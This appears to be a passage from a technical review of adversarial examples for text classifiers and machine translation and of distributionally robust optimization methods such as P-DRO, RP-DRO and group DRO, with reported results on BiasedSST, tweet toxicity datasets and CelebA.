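The meaning-preservation problem is at least as serious in text classification. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which was reasonable given the new wording.

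Morris and colleagues asked people whether changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). The researchers then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people did agree on average, and added a grammar checker. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent, and it fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. Most of the apparent fragility had come from invalid attacks. The stricter filters may also have rejected some valid attacks, so 10.6 percent is probably closer to a lower bound on the classifier's weakness to synonyms.

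Their training results were less encouraging than those of Michel and colleagues. Adding either kind of attack to the training data did not significantly change robustness, even with the stricter and more faithful examples.

In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly found that the usual test settings had largely overestimated the success of targeted attacks, which aim for a specific error in the translation.

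Morris and colleagues also distinguish preserving a text's meaning from making it look unaltered. The 2019 criterion doesn't require an attacked text to look unaltered. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts from nine attacks and a set of originals, and recognized 60.3 percent of the attacked texts as computer-altered. Whether a text looks altered matters to a spammer whose message has to get past a human moderator, but much less to a developer who wants to know whether ordinary misspellings break a translation model.

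### When the old reference no longer fits

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, raised a different objection. The score compares the model's translation of the altered sentence with a reference translation of the original, but even a small alteration may change what the correct translation is. In one of their Chinese examples, replacing words with near neighbours turned a phrase about high technology into one about high-level leadership. The model translated the altered sentence about as well as the original, but its BLEU score against the original reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86.

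They also found a fault that the 2019 criterion cannot detect. In October 2020, Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and for the version with "lost". The change reversed the input's meaning but not the output's, so the target decrease is zero and the attack counts as a failure. For anyone reading the news in Chinese, however, this is a serious mistranslation. The criterion tests whether a model changes its output when it shouldn't, so a separate test is needed for cases where the output should change but doesn't.

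Zhang and colleagues proposed to do without the reference. A second model, $g$, translates the output back into the source language, and the attack's effect is the difference in how well the two sentences survive the round trip:

$$E = s(x,\, g(f(x))) - s(x',\, g(f(x')))$$

A large $E$ means that the attacked sentence came back less similar to its source than the original did. With BLEU as the similarity score, $E$ would probably miss their own election example. If both versions come back as "John Biden just won the election", each differs from its source by one word, and $E$ is zero.

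A round trip also involves two models, and either can make the mistake. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, give a case where the attack looks successful only because the return translation is poor, although the forward translation is good. They add a second round trip that starts from the target language, and accept an attack only if the first trip gives a poor result and the second a good one. The good second result suggests that the return model is sound. This test discards cases where both models failed, including real faults of the model under test.

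When Lai and colleagues replace a phrase in the source for training, they also replace the corresponding phrase in the reference translation. This removes the mismatched pairs that hurt the LSTM in 2019, provided the new phrases correspond to each other.

### Neural measures of meaning

Most newer work measures meaning with neural networks instead of chrF. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are, with a maximum of 1. Morris and colleagues argue that encoders agree with human judgement better than scores based on shared character or word sequences do.

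An encoder still needs a threshold, and researchers don't agree on where to set it. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 after asking people. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests limits for paraphrases that correspond to similarities between 0.80 and 0.95, and warns that different encoders give conflicting scores in specialized fields. Encoders also have different scales, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, uses an encoder called LaBSE, which can overestimate how much meaning survives in very short texts. Nobody had yet checked its attacks with human raters.

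Replacing chrF with COMET on the output side wouldn't solve the problem of the old reference. COMET takes the source, the translation and a reference as inputs. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, kept good translations fixed and swapped in an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. From French to English, the unrelated source lowered the average score from 0.896 to 0.854, while the unrelated reference lowered it to 0.421. Since even an unrelated source barely changes the score, COMET can't be relied on to detect that an attack has altered one word of the source.

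Two projects judge the translation of a rewritten sentence against that sentence, using quality estimators that need no reference translation. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that they become harder to translate. Their encoder threshold is a lenient 0.70, and they state that faithfulness to the original is not an explicit goal. The estimated quality of the translations fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while the rewrites had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) do not require faithfulness at all. Their method turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

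This is a reasonable way to find faults, since a bad translation of any sensible sentence is a fault. But it depends heavily on the estimator, because the search may find texts that the estimator misjudges instead of texts that are hard to translate. Zogaj and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the rewriter against Sentinel, which predicts difficulty from the source text alone. Sentinel's scores fell as intended, but the estimated quality of the translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. Both teams therefore had people check the results, and both checks confirmed that the translations had become worse.

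Dropping the criterion also means no longer testing whether the model translates two versions of the same statement consistently, which was the criterion's purpose. A poor translation of the sentence about Marta is evidence of a weakness, but it can't answer that question.

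## Training against a learned worst-case distribution

The adversarial training of 2019 altered individual sentences. Sub-population shift is a matter of proportions, so Michel and Neubig's next methods changed how much each training example counts. They belong to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which replaces the average loss of ERM with the worst average loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of data distributions:

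$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

The sum is the average loss on examples from $q$, usually written with $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}$. The formula describes a game in which one player chooses the parameters $\theta$ to make the loss small, and an adversary chooses $q$ from $\mathcal{Q}$, called the uncertainty set, to make it large. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distribution the model is used on, the expected loss there can't exceed the worst-case expected loss over $\mathcal{Q}$.

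### Choosing the uncertainty set

A small uncertainty set may leave out the shift that actually occurs, but a large one may include distributions on which no model can do well, such as one that consists entirely of mislabelled examples. Training for these distributions makes the model perform worse on realistic ones.

Developers who know the groups in their data can let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so this version, called group DRO, minimizes that loss. If the loss is 1 on sentences from France and 5 on Canadian ones, group DRO lowers the Canadian loss until it is no longer the highest. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) handles cases where the number of groups a developer can sample varies from round to round, for instance because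 human reviewers are scarce. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and collecting labels for dialect or race costs money and raises ethical problems.

Without labels, developers can limit how far $q$ may move from the training distribution $p$. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right]$$

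The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if $q$ gives any probability to examples that never occur under $p$. An adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over one tenth of the data has a divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The distributions whose divergence is within a given limit form a "divergence ball". The worst case in this ball has an exact solution, in which each example's weight depends only on its loss. A mislabelled sentence can therefore get as much weight as a correctly labelled one from a neglected dialect, if both have the same loss.

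### A language model as the adversary

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proposed a set between these two. In their method, P-DRO, the adversary is a generative model $q_\psi$, with parameters $\psi$, that assigns a probability to every pair of a text and a label. They used a small language model of the GPT-2 type and kept it within a KL limit $\kappa$:

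$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\ \ell_\theta(x,y)$$

Playing this game directly doesn't work well, because a poor adversary would generate nonsense for the main model to train on. Michel and colleagues therefore train the main model only on real examples and multiply each loss by the likelihood ratio $q_\psi(x,y)/q_{\psi_0}(x,y)$. Here $q_{\psi_0}$, the same language model as the adversary after ordinary training on the dataset, stands in for the unknown $p$. If the adversary makes a tweet three times as probable as it was under $q_{\psi_0}$, the tweet's loss counts three times as much. The adversary starts as a copy of $q_{\psi_0}$, so all the ratios start at 1 and the first training step is plain ERM.

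The adversary's own training needed two further changes. A strict KL limit is hard to enforce on a neural network, so Michel and colleagues replaced it with a penalty of strength $\tau$. With some approximation, the ideal adversary $q^*$ then multiplies each example's original probability by $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, up to a constant. Moving $q_\psi$ towards $q^*$ by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$ would mean averaging over the adversary's own samples, which gives very noisy gradients. They minimized $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$ instead, a swap they concede is crude because the two divergences can have different minima. The adversary's loss becomes

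$$-\frac{1}{Z}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\right]$$

where $Z$ is the average of the weights $e^{\ell/\tau}$, estimated from recent batches. This is ordinary language-model training on real examples, except that examples with a high loss count for more.

The parameter $\tau$ controls how much more weight high-loss examples get. For two examples with losses of 0.1 and 0.5, the weights at $\tau = 1$ are $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the second gets about 60 percent of the total. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ and $e^{5} \approx 148$, and the second gets 98 percent. Most of the experiments used $\tau = 0.01$, at which the second example would get almost all the weight. In practice the adversary moves towards these weights in small steps, and the size of those steps mattered far more than $\tau$ did.

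Michel and colleagues tested the changes on an artificial problem with one common and one rare group. The unmodified game scored 49.85 percent on the worse group, about the same as ERM's 49.75 percent, while the full method reached 64.32 percent.

### When to stop

Developers usually save a model at intervals and keep the version with the lowest average error on held-out validation data. Average error can hide poor performance on rare groups, so P-DRO also saves the adversary at each interval and uses every saved adversary to reweight the validation loss of every saved model. The developer keeps the model whose worst reweighted loss is lowest. P-DRO excludes adversaries with an estimated KL divergence above $\log 10$, which roughly rules out those that concentrate on less than a tenth of the data.

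### The planted shortcut

For their first language experiment, Michel and colleagues created BiasedSST by adding a misleading clue to sentences from film reviews. They put "so ," in front of 95 percent of the negative sentences and 5 percent of the positive ones. A model must decide whether each sentence is positive or negative. The sentences fall into four groups, positive and negative, each with and without "so ,". The model's robust accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

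| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15 ± 0.97 | 95.09 |
| DRO with a KL ball | 28.11 ± 2.16 | 92.45 |
| P-DRO | 34.98 ± 9.39 | 84.21 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71 ± 3.03 | 77.91 |

The averages use the training proportions, and the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs. A program that only checked for "so ," would have an average accuracy of 95 percent and a robust accuracy of 0, so ERM learned almost nothing but the shortcut. Much of P-DRO's loss in average accuracy comes from relying less on this false clue.

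P-DRO is a large improvement on ERM, but its robust accuracy of 35 percent is below the roughly 50 percent that random guessing would score in every group, so the model still relies heavily on the clue. P-DRO's lead over the KL ball is also uncertain given the spread of its results. The adversary evidently does not need to model the data well, since a weaker language model, which was more than four times worse at predicting the reviews, worked slightly better and reached 43.68.

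The stopping rule greatly affected P-DRO's robust accuracy. In one comparison on validation data, choosing the model by average error gave a robust accuracy of 0, compared with 32.17 using the saved adversaries and 50.95 using the true groups.

### Toxic tweets and dialect

Classifiers for abusive language often treat features of minority dialects as signs of abuse. Michel and colleagues tested P-DRO on two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, with labels such as "hateful", "offensive" and "spam". Each group paired one label with one of four varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. P-DRO did not use the varieties in training.

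On the smaller collection, robust accuracy rose from 53.19 ± 1.70 with ERM to 69.06 ± 1.70, close to the 74.50 of group DRO with known groups, and average accuracy stayed at about 69. This gain is the clearest success in the 2021 paper. On the larger collection, robust accuracy rose from 19.57 ± 7.00 to 30.25 ± 10.13, compared with 55.23 for group DRO. That gain is much less certain because the runs varied widely.

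An automatic classifier assigned the dialect labels. Earlier research found that the labels correlate highly with self-reported race, but some tweets will be in the wrong group, so the scores measure fairness to these speakers only approximately.

### Learning the weights directly

P-DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, and suitable image models proved far too slow. But the main model only ever uses the ratio between two probabilities. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022), Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig trained a network to produce that ratio directly. In this method, RP-DRO, the adversary can be an ordinary classifier network that gives each example a score $h_\psi(x,y)$. The weight of example $i$ in a batch of $n$ is

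$$r_i = \frac{e^{h_\psi(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{h_\psi(x_j,y_j)}}$$

The weights in each batch sum to 1, because otherwise the adversary could raise the loss by giving every example more weight. The main model minimizes $\sum_i r_i\,\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$, while the adversary maximizes the same sum minus a KL penalty. Because of the normalization, an example's weight depends on the other examples in its batch, and robust accuracy was lower with batches of 4 or 8 examples than with 16 or more.

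On BiasedSST, RP-DRO reached an average accuracy of 86.60 and a robust accuracy of 50.70 ± 7.33, about what guessing would give on the worst group. On the larger tweet collection, it reached a robust accuracy of 53.52 ± 1.66 without group labels, close to group DRO's 55.23.

The results on images were more mixed. The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are only 0.85 percent of the training data. RP-DRO raised robust accuracy from 40.33 to 55.78, but group DRO with known groups reached 89.22. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, RP-DRO scored 73.49 and a KL ball 72.21, a difference well within the spread.

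### Why a weaker adversary can be better

A divergence ball allows any reweighting within its limit, so its adversary is stronger than a neural network adversary. Michel and colleagues suspected that this strength was the problem, because it lets the adversary pick out individual noisy examples. To test this, they gave each BiasedSST training example a 10% chance of a random label. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points with the divergence balls and by about 5 with RP-DRO.

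They also looked at which validation examples each adversary weighted most. Positive reviews with "so ," make up 2.5 percent of the data. They made up 26 percent of the tenth that the RP-DRO adversary weighted most, but only 9 percent of the tenth with the highest loss. The other high-loss examples included reviews that are simply hard to classify, such as "so, an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss."

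In a further test on an artificial problem, the adversary took several training steps for each step of the main model. This should bring the adversary closer to the true worst case, but robust accuracy fell, and it fell further with larger adversaries. A large adversary with enough training time can approach the divergence-ball solution, which puts weight on noise. Training also becomes unstable, and with 100 adversary steps per model step, even a simple linear model failed to converge. RP-DRO works partly because it never fully solves the optimization problem it defines. This makes it hard to state what shift a trained model can withstand, since the real uncertainty set depends on step sizes and network design as well as on the KL limit.

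### Balancing the data instead

A much simpler remedy is to balance the groups before training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, either discarded examples from the larger groups until all were equal or sampled the smaller groups more often. After balancing, a clue like "so ," no longer predicts the label. They compared these methods with ERM and group DRO on four standard datasets, including CelebA and MultiNLI, the inference task in which negation words suggest a contradiction:

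| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | MultiNLI | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 82.9 | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| Discarding data to equalize groups | Yes | 85.6 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

All accuracies are for the worst group. Discarding data came within 2 points of group DRO on average and took about 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. MultiNLI was the exception, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because its false clue appears in too few examples to justify discarding most of the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for the successes by proving that balancing helps a type of linear classifier when extreme values are common in the data.

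Idrissi and colleagues' ERM score on CelebA challenges RP-DRO more than the balancing results do. They got 79.7 with ERM, while Michel and colleagues got 40.33 with ERM and 55.78 with RP-DRO. The two teams tuned their models differently, and Idrissi and colleagues also used group labels in the validation data to choose each model. Without those labels, the averages in their comparison fell by 10 to 24 points.

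A good part of the apparent benefit of these methods comes from how researchers choose the final model, as Michel and colleagues' own figures also show. On the larger tweet collection, using group labels to choose the ERM model raised its robust accuracy from 19.57 to 34.07, higher than P-DRO's accuracy without them. In the 2022 batch-size test, ERM on BiasedSST scored 32.97 instead of 2.15, probably because the rule for choosing the model was different. The adversary still helps, since P-DRO reached 47.61 on the tweets when it too had group labels for validation.

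A developer who can label a validation set by group should therefore do that first, and try balancing the data before training a second network. Michel and colleagues name training that second network as RP-DRO's main drawback. The learned adversary is most useful when nobody knows the groups. Balancing the classes would do little for BiasedSST, for example, because its positive and negative reviews are already about equally common.

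### When the groups are wrong

Knowing some groups isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, a paper that Michel and Neubig co-wrote, show this with a small example. Translated into a filter for abusive comments, it involves two equally large groups, each with comments in a certain dialect and comments in standard English:

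| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect comments | All abusive | Half abusive |
| Standard comments | Half abusive | None abusive |

In reality, half of dialect comments and half of standard English comments are abusive, but in the combined data dialect predicts abuse. Breaking this link requires more weight on harmless dialect comments, which are all in group 2. Group DRO can only raise the weight of the whole group, including its harmless standard English comments, and those strengthen the link between standard English and harmlessness. Half of the dialect comments would be abusive only if group 1 had no weight, and half of the standard English comments would be abusive only if group 2 had no weight, so no mixture of the two groups gives both kinds of comment the correct rate.

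Zhou and colleagues' remedy, GC-DRO, weights the examples within each group as well as the groups themselves. It was more robust than ERM and group DRO in tests on face photographs, natural language inference and toxicity.

### Going beyond the training data

P-DRO and RP-DRO can only reweight examples already in the training set. P-DRO's language model could in principle generate new text, but the main model never trains on it.

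Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, removed this restriction by training the main model on the adversary's output. Their adversary is a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It is trained to generate data on which the main model does badly, but it must still reconstruct the original training data with an error below a set limit. This limit bounds $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. This divergence becomes infinite if $q$ leaves out something that occurs under $p$, but $q$ can include new examples.

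*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extended the method to other generative models and compared it with P-DRO on forecasting emissions from electricity generation. The models were trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on other years and on data from Texas, Queensland and Britain. The average squared error was 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0259 for P-DRO and 0.0163 for the new method. Adding diffusion-generated data without an adversary lowered the error to 0.0271, so extra data helped even without a search for the worst case, but adding the search clearly helped further.

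Generating examples may be harder for text than for series of numbers. A slightly altered electricity curve is still plausible, but a generated tweet may be nonsense or have the wrong label, which is why Michel and colleagues used only real examples.

### DRO in large language models

Researchers have since applied DRO to the training of large language models, mostly with groups or fixed formulas. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort mathematics problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them. The groups change as the model improves, and nobody has to label them. One version gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, and the other gives them more attempts without raising the total number. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two versions raised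 the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 10.6 and 10.1 percent, relative to uniform training. This is evidence that DRO helps models learn hard problems, but it does not show that DRO helps them withstand a shift.

Three other methods from 2026 are closer to the original purpose. *RobustDebias* aims to reduce bias by using group DRO over sentences that mention gender, religion or other demographic traits. The method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* alters the vectors that represent a prompt, then uses a divergence ball to concentrate training on the alterations that do the most damage. *TPO* trains models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and takes the worst case over the preferences, the prompts and the group proportions.
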